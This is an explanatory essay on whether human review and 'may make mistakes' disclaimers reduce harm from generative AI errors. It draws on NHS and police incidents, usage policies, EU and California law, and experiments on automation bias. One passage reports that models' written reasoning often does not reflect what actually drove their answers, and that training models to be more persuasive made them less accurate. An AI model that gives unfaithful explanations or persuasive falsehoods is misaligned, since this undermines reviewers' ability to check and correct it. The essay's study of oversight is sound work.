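# Whether human review and "not professional advice" disclaimers reduce harm from errors in generative AI outputs

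## What review and disclaimers are, and how a benefit would be measured

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, code or speech using patterns learned from large collections of examples. Some of its output is wrong, and the companies that make or use it rely on two safeguards. In human review, also called keeping a human in the loop, a person examines an output before it takes effect and can correct or reject it. A disclaimer is a notice that the output may be wrong or is not professional advice. Testing whether either safeguard reduces harm requires care in deciding what to count.

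Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that a healthy London man in his mid-20s was invited to a diabetic eye screening, though he had never had diabetes. The invitation apparently came from a summary in his medical record written by an AI tool called Annie. He had gone to hospital around that time with tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain and probable heart disease, added Type 2 diabetes with a list of drugs and doses, and placed the hospital at "456 Care Road" in "Health City". According to a health service representative, a human reviewer at the doctors' practice spotted the mistake and began a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. A nurse and the patient found the error at a routine blood test.

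Much of that summary was hallucination, which is plausible generated content that is false or has no basis in any source. Other errors are harder to notice. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. An AI tool dropped the word "null", and the patient heard that the damage was there. A reviewer who only reads a draft for sense might question "Health City" but has no reason to question "demyelination". Catching the missing word requires verification, which means checking a claim in the output against a separate source, in this case the test result.

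Some organisations require staff to check AI outputs. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* covers ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note. Staff must check the draft before adding it to a patient's record, and they are responsible for its accuracy.

Disclaimers require less of people than review does. Microsoft's chat assistant Copilot displays "Copilot may make mistakes" at the bottom of its screen, according to Briefly's *UK police blame Microsoft Copilot for intelligence mistake*. West Midlands Police used Copilot while assessing the risk from fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and the force's intelligence included a match against West Ham that never took place, according to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026). The Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary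 report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), found that senior officers repeated Copilot's false claims to MPs and to the local safety group that barred the fans. The committee concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". The notice did not prevent that failure, but nobody knows how many other users read it and checked what Copilot told them.

### Error, harm and liability

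Error, harm and liability are distinct in practice, though people often confuse them. An error is a fault in the output, harm is the damage that fault does to someone, and liability determines who pays for that damage.

In the London case, the error was a false diagnosis on file. The harm, as far as Nolan reports it, was a worried evening, a pointless invitation and some lost staff time. It would have been much worse if a doctor had prescribed from the invented drug list, and there would have been none if nobody had opened the file again. Whether the patient, the practice or the software company should bear the cost is a separate question from how much harm the error caused.

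The distinction matters most for disclaimers. A notice can warn the user, which may prevent harm. It can also help the provider argue that the user should bear the loss, though its legal effect is uncertain. A notice that does only the second may benefit the provider without reducing users' losses. Liability can still affect harm indirectly, since whoever expects to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them, but any such effect needs separate evidence.

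### From an error to a loss

An error has to get through several stages before it costs anyone anything, and multiplying the stages gives the expected harm:

expected harm = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × share acted on × loss per case

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer detects and then corrects or rejects. Detection alone does not count, because an error can still get through, as it did when the London reviewer noticed the mistake and the false version still went into the record. The share acted on is the share of uncaught errors that somebody relies on, and the loss per case is the average harm when they do.

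Organisations add review to catch more errors. To the extent that providers post disclaimers to protect users rather than themselves, the aim is to reduce the share of errors that users act on. A user who takes the notice seriously will ignore a doubtful answer or verify it first. Neither safeguard makes the software err less often. A disclaimer gives users only general knowledge, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out that knowing that models hallucinate is different from catching a hallucination in one's own work under time pressure.

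In a hypothetical example, a company uses AI to draft 10,000 messages, of which 200 (2%) are wrong. Reviewers catch 120 of the wrong messages (60%), and the other 80 go out. Recipients act on half of the wrong messages they receive and lose £100 each time. The expected harm is £10,000 without review and £4,000 with it, so review prevents £6,000 of harm.

The last two factors in the formula have to describe the errors that escape review, which may differ from the average error. Suppose that 180 of the 200 errors are trivial and cost £5 each, while 20 are serious and cost £1,000 each. If the 120 errors that reviewers catch are all trivial, the catch rate is still 60%, but the harm falls by only about 3%. This is a realistic worry, since Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch and that convincing false answers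 cause the trouble. A catch rate is therefore of little use for estimating harm unless we also know which errors reviewers caught.

### False alarms

Review can also do damage. A reviewer may reject a correct output or change it for the worse, which is a false alarm. If reviewers in the invented example spoil 1% of the 9,800 correct messages, the full picture looks like this:

| | Reviewer lets it through | Reviewer changes or rejects it |
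|---|---|---|
| Message is wrong | 80 missed errors | 120 caught errors |
| Message is right | 9,702 sound messages | 98 false alarms |

The catch rate comes from the top row alone (120 out of 200) and the false-alarm rate from the bottom row (98 out of 9,800). Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, nearly half of the 218 interventions were on correct messages, because correct messages far outnumber those with errors. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate but would also reject every correct message. Peh and colleagues therefore treat checking as a signal detection problem, in which the catch rate and the false-alarm rate are considered together.

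The costs of reviewers' time and false alarms reduce the gain. Reviewing 10,000 messages at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours, which costs £2,500 at £30 an hour. If each false alarm costs £10 to put right, false alarms add another £980. That leaves about £2,520 of the £6,000 gain.

Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, use a similar table for users to define over-reliance (accepting an incorrect output) and under-reliance (ignoring a correct one). A disclaimer that made people distrust every answer equally would reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance, and with 98% of messages correct, the second effect could easily be larger. Passi and colleagues also note that such tables assume each output is wholly right or wholly wrong and that somebody knows which. A generated report with forty correct statements and two false ones is neither. Anyone measuring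 review has to decide whether to count documents or individual claims, and the catch rate can differ greatly between the two.

### How trust in a check can use up the gain

So far the example has assumed that nothing else changes when the company adds review, but people may behave differently once they believe that somebody is checking. Taking more risk in response to a safety measure is called risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a research review that found the effect in some settings and not in others. It depended on how visible the measure was, how effective people thought it was, how motivated they were to change their behaviour and how much control they had.

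In the invented example, the company might send more messages because it trusts its reviewers, and its staff might write the AI's drafting instructions less carefully.

| Situation | Messages | Error rate | Catch rate | Wrong messages sent | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10,000 | 2% | 0% | 200 | £10,000 |
| Review, nothing else changes | 10,000 | 2% | 60% | 80 | £4,000 |
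| Review, output doubles | 20,000 | 2% | 60% | 160 | £8,000 |
| Review, output doubles, drafting slips | 20,000 | 3% | 60% | 240 | £12,000 |

With a catch rate of 60%, review no longer reduces total harm once the number of wrong drafts reaches 2.5 times its old level, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The last row is past that point. Harm per message is still lower there than without review (60p against £1), and the additional messages may have been worth sending. Whether review "worked" in that row depends on whether we measure total harm or average harm per message.

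The only natural experiment that comes close found much smaller responses than these. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied projects on the code-sharing site GitHub whose maintainers began using an AI reviewer alongside their own checks. Code submissions from human accounts rose by about 8% and those from automated accounts by about 5%, and maintainers reviewed about 10% more submissions. The human increase came mostly in the first month and later turned into a decline, while the automated increase lasted. The parallel with human review is loose because the added checker was software, but the result suggests that an extra check can lead to more submissions, though far too few to cancel a catch rate of 60%.

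There is little evidence that people work less carefully when they know a second check will follow. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had people search images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors. Neither inspector reduced their effort when the second could not see the first one's marks, but the second searched for less time when the marks were visible. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

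The reviewer's effort looks like the weaker point. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to inspect circuit boards, some alone and some after a robot that had marked nearly every defect correctly. Students checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of five defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. If the catch rate in the invented example fell by the same proportion, from 60% to 47%, 106 wrong messages would get through instead of 80.

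The largest change in volume may come earlier, when an organisation decides whether to use the software at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight create a false sense of security and so justify the use of flawed systems in government. If he is right about a given system, the promise of review raises the number of outputs from zero to 10,000 and so leads to the 80 wrong messages.

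### Compared with what?

Green's argument shows why measuring a benefit requires a comparison, and why the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed output isolates the effect of review, and showing the same answers with and without a notice isolates the effect of the notice. Neither comparison establishes whether an organisation should have used AI in the first place. If staff writing by hand would have made 50 mistakes in those 10,000 messages, AI with review leaves 30 more wrong messages than no AI, even though the reviewers caught 120. Peh and colleagues, summarising many experiments, report that people working with AI do better on average than people working alone, but often worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

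Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they warn that it can introduce errors of its own. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to measure part of this. People do the work with and without the tool, and an auditor who does not know which is which checks the finished products for errors. Dividing the time the tool saves by the number of additional errors that got through gives a break-even correction time per error. Lijo applies this to an experiment in which management consultants did a task that its designers had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them were right. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more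 wrong answers per hundred, so the tool saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. Without the control group, the experiment could not have shown that the tool made the answers worse.

Organisations seldom collect figures like these. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, as saying that there is some understanding of how much time AI scribes save in British healthcare, but very little of what that time makes possible.

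Reviewers' own records cannot show how many errors they missed, and neither can the amount of editing they did. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people testing AI systems for faults could have an AI tool draft their reports, and they submitted 150 of 160 such reports without changing a word. Those 150 drafts may have been fine, or few testers may have read them closely. Finding out which requires an independent audit or seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the outputs to see how many the reviewers find. Audits have to be large when errors are rare. Lijo calculates that showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of outputs are wrong takes about 300 audited outputs with no failures.

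Published scandals can't be used to calculate how often AI outputs contain errors. A database of AI incidents includes only cases that someone noticed and thought worth reporting. It omits the errors nobody found and the outputs that were correct, so the total number of outputs is missing. The health service representative in Nolan's story called the false diabetes record a "one-off", which is also a claim about how often errors occur and needs the same data to support it.

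A usable error figure requires a known number of outputs. Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and counted the errors in the notes, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026), which describes their preprint. Even that figure needs a baseline, because medical records contained mistakes before AI scribes were introduced. *Quarter of patients 'have found errors in their medical records'* (Campbell, 2025) reports that in a survey of 1,800 adults in England, almost one in four patients had found errors in their records, and some records listed illnesses the patients had never had. The survey counts patients who noticed an error at any time, while an audit of scribes counts errors in individual notes, so comparing the two numbers cannot establish whether scribes made records better or worse.

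## What a duty to review assumes about the reviewer

Few organisations have measured how many errors their reviewers catch, but AI companies and governments already require people to review generated output. These requirements reduce harm only if reviewers are able and willing to meet them.

### Who requires review

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires review when a customer uses the company's Claude models to advise or decide about individuals in eleven high-risk areas, including law, medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. To qualify, a reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the result, and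 the customer must tell the affected person that AI was involved.

This wording took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, but the scope of the review requirement seems to have changed. An earlier announcement, Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, limited the requirement to consumer-facing outputs. It now applies to anyone who produces a high-risk recommendation, with exceptions for general information, internal drafting and some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim.

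OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The previous version of this rule did not mention tools. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes it as prohibiting the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional. Under the new wording, tenants who ask ChatGPT about their own eviction do not seem to break the rule, and no professional has to see the answer. A separate clause prohibits customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as housing, medicine and credit. OpenAI defines neither "appropriate involvement" nor "human review".

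The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Under Article 26, set out on the Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and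 authority" and support them.

Neither article applies yet. Under the amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

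California's AB 3030, which took effect on 1 January 2025 according to the National Law Review, treats review as an alternative to a notice. *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, covers clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must carry a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. They may leave out both if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message, but the law sets no standard for that review.

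### Five premises

The case for all these duties is that a human reviewer will stop wrong outputs before they do damage. That requires five things to be true of the reviewer:

1. The reviewer can recognise the error.
2. The reviewer has time to look for it.
3. The reviewer has evidence that does not come from the output itself.
4. The reviewer has the authority to refuse or change the output.
5. The reviewer has a reason to use that authority.

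An error can get through if any one of these five assumptions fails. If each held for 90% of wrong outputs, independently of the others, reviewers would stop only 59% of those outputs (0.9 to the fifth power), close to the 60% catch rate in the earlier example.

The rules require reviewers to be qualified so that they can recognise errors. Expertise helps with errors that are visible on the page, but much less with omissions. Suppose an AI tool summarises a 90-minute witness interview for a detective. Every sentence in the summary is true, but it leaves out the witness's remark that she had seen the suspect's photograph online before she picked him out. Any competent detective would see why the remark matters, but nothing in the summary shows that it is missing. In a paper on policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) point out that an output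 can mislead as a whole even when no single part of it is wrong.

Time is a problem even when the errors are easy to see. If a company receives 400 job applications and an AI tool recommends rejecting 380 of them, a manager who spends three minutes checking each rejection needs 19 hours. A manager with one four-hour afternoon has 38 seconds for each. None of the rules above sets a minimum time for review. The EU's requirement that deployers give overseers "necessary support" comes closest, but it does not mention time.

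Reviewers may also lack independent evidence without realising it, for example when they rely on the model's own explanation of its answer. Relins and Birks describe research by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that the reasoning a model writes out often does not reflect the factors that determined its answer. A reviewer who asks the model to justify a risk assessment therefore gets a second generated text that also needs checking. A persuasive argument is also poor evidence that the answer is correct. Relins and Birks cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

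Exemptions in the rules can make this worse. Anthropic's policy does not require review of internal summaries that are not the final recommendation. A doctor might carefully compare a recommended treatment with a summary of the patient's record, without knowing that AI wrote the summary and invented a diagnosis in it. The recommendation and the evidence the doctor checks it against would then contain the same error. Relins and Birks raise a similar problem with any rule that reserves scrutiny for high-stakes uses. A summary of an incident report looks like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may later rely on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

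Formal authority can be hard to use. For example, a benefits officer might be allowed to override an AI recommendation to stop someone's payments, but need a written justification and a manager's signature to do so, while approving it takes one click. The officer would have the formal power that Anthropic and the EU require, but each use would take time and might strain goodwill. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

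California has since legislated on clinicians' authority, in a bill that became law on 30 September 2026, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). Clinics must take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgment when decision-support software informs their care. They also may not let AI perform, on its own, clinical functions that legally require a licence. Earlier drafts would also have required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, but legislators dropped that requirement. The final law protects a clinician's power to disagree with the software, but a clinic is not obviously in breach if a clinician never uses that power.

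Insurance shows why the reviewer's incentives matter. Anthropic requires review before an insurer denies a claim but not before it pays one in full, which makes sense for a rule meant to protect individuals. But insurers have a financial reason to catch wrongful payments and much less reason to catch wrongful denials, so the policy relies on reviewers in the cases where their employer saves money if they miss the error. Making reviewers responsible for accuracy helps only if someone is likely to discover the mistake and trace it to them. Lawyers who file invented citations risk court sanctions, but most reviewers face nothing comparable.

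### Approving, monitoring and auditing

People can review AI outputs by approving each one, by monitoring a running system and stepping in, or by auditing a sample. These methods place different demands on the reviewer.

Anthropic requires approval of each high-risk recommendation, and the EU's two-person check on biometric matches works the same way. Approval can stop an error before it affects anyone, but all five premises have to hold for every output.

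Monitoring suits systems that act continuously. Where Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection, and a controller independent of the model must enforce limits on things like speed, force or dose. Those limits matter because a person watching a robot arm may have less than a second to react. Monitoring also requires a visible sign of trouble, which a reviewer won't get from a false sentence in an otherwise normal letter.

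An auditor checks a small number of outputs thoroughly, often after they have taken effect. The 83 hours that reviewers spent on 10,000 messages in the earlier example would give an auditor nearly 17 minutes for each of 300 randomly chosen messages. With an error rate of 2%, the auditor would expect to find about six errors, enough to show that the drafting tool needs fixing. The other 194 or so wrong messages would still reach their recipients. An audit mostly protects future recipients, and only if the organisation acts on the results.

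Gaube and colleagues recommend combining several layers of oversight, in which some people correct individual outputs in real time, others look for patterns across many outputs and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual obligations. The review clauses described above deal mostly with individual outputs and live intervention. None of them explicitly requires auditing samples of outputs, though the EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on monitoring products after they go on the market.

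### Nominal and effective review

Review is nominal if a person has approved the output, and effective if that person's examination reduces harm. A useful test of effectiveness is whether the reviewer would have acted differently if the output had been wrong. Approval records cannot be used to apply this test, because they look the same whether or not anyone read the output.

As worded, the rules make it easy to prove that a review took place but hard to enforce an effective one. Anthropic's phrase "meaningfully review" at least implies that a signature is not enough, but the policy does not explain what makes a review meaningful. Anthropic monitors how customers use its models and can suspend those who break the rules, but the review happens in the customer's workplace, where Anthropic presumably cannot see how carefully anyone reads.

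Under AB 3030, nominal review could leave patients worse off than no review. If a nurse skims a generated message and misses a wrong dose, the clinic may still leave out both the AI notice and the instructions for contacting a human. The patient then receives the same error with less reason to question it and no obvious person to ask. A nurse who reads carefully and corrects the dose probably helps the patient more than a notice would. Skimming and careful reading could both plausibly count as "read and reviewed".

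The EU's approach to automation bias has a related weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can train overseers to recognise over-reliance, but the deployer decides how many cases they must clear each day. A caseworker with 38 seconds per file will probably miss errors even if she knows what automation bias is. Article 26 gives deployers some responsibility for this, but it leaves them wide discretion over what counts as "necessary support".

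### Does real verification mean redoing the work?

Relins and Birks argue that for many tasks, effective review would defeat the purpose of using AI. Older police software typically produced something narrow, such as a risk score with a known error rate. Officers did not have to check the calculation, only add context that the software lacked and decide whether the score made sense. A general-purpose model instead writes the analysis that an officer or analyst would otherwise have written. To find a mistake in it, they must either already know the correct analysis, which makes the draft redundant, or work it out, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that organisations can have the promised automation only to the extent that they relax oversight.

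This is a strong objection, but it assumes that checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it, which isn't always true. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 83 and 97 do. Some factual claims are also quick to check. Assessing the risk from a group of football fans may take days, while looking up whether their team ever played West Ham takes about a minute. West Midlands Police could have caught that error without repeating the assessment.

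Most analytical work involves both quick and slow checks. Suppose an AI tool condenses a 200-page case file into 20 factual statements, each with a page reference. Checking each statement against its page takes perhaps 40 minutes in total and would catch invented facts and misquotations, but it would not reliably reveal what the summary left out. To find omissions, the reviewer has to read the whole file, which takes 400 minutes at two minutes a page, and most of the time saving disappears.

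The objection therefore holds for omissions, emphasis and overall judgement, but not for individual claims that a reviewer can trace to a source. Relins and Birks go too far in calling the combination of speed and safety "incoherent", because a reviewer doesn't always need the whole correct analysis to spot a mistake. A doctor who knows that a patient has never had diabetes can strike out that diagnosis without rewriting the rest of the summary. Since partial checking still gives some protection, organisations face a trade-off between speed and safety that varies with the task. In police intelligence, where a missing fact can matter more than a false one, the trade-off looks about as bad as Relins and Birks suggest.

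Easy checks can also create too much confidence. Programmers can run automatic tests on generated code, which makes it one of the easier outputs to verify. Relins and Birks cite Rein (2025), who found that code that passed such tests was often still unfit for use. The tests are still useful because they expose some faulty code without anyone having to rewrite it, but passing them shows only that the code meets the criteria tested.

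### Green's critique and the best reply

Ben Green's 2021 critique of oversight mandates, published before ChatGPT, is broader than that of Relins and Birks, who accept that people can oversee narrow tools such as risk scores. Green argued that people generally cannot do what oversight policies require, even with the government algorithms of that time. He proposed institutional oversight instead, under which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit its case to democratic review.

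The best reply is that bad review often results from bad design. Gaube and colleagues accept that overseers miss errors and that effective oversight is sometimes impossible, but they treat it as something an organisation can build by giving trained people a defined role, enough time, suitable tools and real power to intervene. On this view, the manager with 38 seconds per application shows that the company needs to change the job, not that nobody could do it well. However, Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. Until someone shows that a particular arrangement catches errors, Green's demand for evidence before deployment still seems reasonable.

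A more practical reply is that many businesses would probably use generative AI with or without a review rule. Green's worry that oversight rules justify flawed systems is most serious when an agency would otherwise have rejected the system. If businesses would use AI anyway, even reviewers who catch only 20% of errors prevent some harm, provided they introduce fewer errors than they catch and don't make anyone else less careful. This reply doesn't apply when weak review replaces another safeguard, as it can under AB 3030.

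## Why people accept wrong output from a machine

Reviewers who have the skill, time, evidence and authority to correct an error sometimes accept it anyway. Psychologists studied this in cockpits and control rooms decades before generative AI, and researchers now apply many of the same terms to chatbots.

### Automation bias, complacency and delegation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony in automated process control, such as running a chemical plant. Engineers automate the process because they consider people unreliable, but then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets little practice at running the plant and has to pay attention for hours while almost nothing happens, which people do badly. Raja Parasuraman, Linda Skitka and other psychologists later studied similar problems in simulated flight.

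Automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, as when a doctor signs a generated note that lists diabetes although the patient's blood tests are normal. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as the detective in the earlier example would if he relied on the AI summary of the witness interview and never learned about the photograph.

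Complacency means checking less as trust grows. A reviewer who has seen a tool get hundreds of letters right may stop opening the files they are based on. This does no damage while the letters are correct, so it can go unnoticed for a long time.

Trusting a machine can also be sensible. If a tool is right 98% of the time and an employee working alone is right 90% of the time, accepting every output produces fewer mistakes than redoing the work. But an employee who accepts every output catches none of the tool's errors, so the employer would be wrong to count on that employee as a safeguard.

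In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own judgement with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it, as when using a calculator. They consider surrender broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether. They accept, however, that surrender can be reasonable when the system has a better record than the person.

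### How often people follow a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in total. Participants solved seven puzzles of a kind in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer about half the time, at random, and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, always with a short explanation.

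In the first experiment, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a laboratory, some with access to the chatbot. Those with access used it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they accepted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give the right answer, a gain of 25 percentage points, and 31.5% when it was set to give a wrong one, a loss of 14 points (15 in the paper's abstract). Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

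The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided, and the group without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Many of those who followed the chatbot would probably have made the same mistake alone. The 14-point loss is a fairer measure of the damage, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. The data also don't fully justify the label "surrender", which Shaw and Nave apply to every accepted wrong answer, because some participants may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing.

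Although the chatbot was wrong half the time, participants who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those who didn't. At these rates, it would have improved average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. An organisation could therefore see better results after introducing AI even if its staff rarely caught the AI's mistakes.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling the two apart and not just more suspicious. Each participant also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, which allows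 a comparison of the share solved:

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Even when they were paid for accuracy and given feedback, people did much worse with a chatbot that gave wrong answers than with no chatbot. Shaw and Nave always combined pay and feedback, so it is unclear which one helped. This matters for review because an employer can easily pay for accuracy, but a reviewer who approves a wrong letter may never learn of the mistake.

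### When checking is the task

The people in these experiments were solving puzzles and could use the chatbot if they liked, but nobody had asked them to check it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, set a task much closer to human review. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that real language models had made. They scored only the answers for the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

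The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors they could find only by applying the reporting rules, even though a summary of the rules was on the screen. A reviewer can find a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but has to think about what a figure means to notice that it breaks a rule when it matches the table.

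Beck and colleagues also tried offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants and making the first three figures all correct or all wrong. Neither made a difference. When people had to type in the correct figure for each error they reported, they reported fewer errors. They missed more real errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement and 66% without).

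Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had completed a questionnaire about AI. The sceptics among them caught more errors and were more accurate overall than those who liked AI. Shaw and Nave similarly found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers.

The sceptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment also raised more false alarms, but this barely lowered their scores because more than half of the figures were wrong. If only 2% of outputs were wrong, as in the earlier example of the company sending messages, false alarms would matter far more, and a sceptic could easily be less accurate than a trusting colleague. The experiment therefore doesn't show that companies should hire only sceptics as reviewers. It also had no group that extracted the figures without a suggestion, so some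 of the missed errors may have come from the difficulty of the tables rather than from trust in AI.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested the effect of believing that a machine produced an answer. They gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had chosen the grade and others that an AI system had. The suggested grade was always wrong. The teachers could work out the fair grade, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved.

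When the suggested grade was too harsh, the teachers' grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they believed a colleague had made the suggestion, and 1.6 points if they believed an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

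Megalokonomou explains the effect in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* by saying that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence", but the evidence for this is weak. Goulas and colleagues estimate that beliefs about the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect, but they asked about those beliefs only after the teachers had chosen a grade. On average, the teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when it was strict. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

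### What makes errors easy to accept

The suggested grade seems to have mattered more than the label. Even teachers who thought the grade came from a colleague corrected only about half of the three-point error in the harsh version. This looks like anchoring, the tendency to start from a number or draft and adjust it too little. Since no group of teachers graded without a suggestion, some of the uncorrected half may reflect disagreement about what the answers were worth. But if anchoring explains most of it, hiding that AI wrote a draft would not help much, because a reviewer would still start from the draft.

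A draft can also anchor a reviewer's attention. Someone reviewing a finished letter tends to ask only whether each sentence is acceptable, without considering what the letter should contain, as they would have to if they were writing it from scratch. This is probably one reason reviewers miss omissions.

Generated text also lacks many of the signs that people use to spot doubtful work. A junior employee who doesn't understand a case may write vaguely, leave gaps or ask a question, but a language model can describe an invented diagnosis as smoothly as a real one. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), as one would expect if nothing about the wrong ones made them pause.

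A ready answer can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and chose questions that their AI tool nearly always got wrong. In the first of their five experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. Across the groups that had no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from 30 to 76 out of 100. Since people with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, some must have given up correct answers they would have reached alone.

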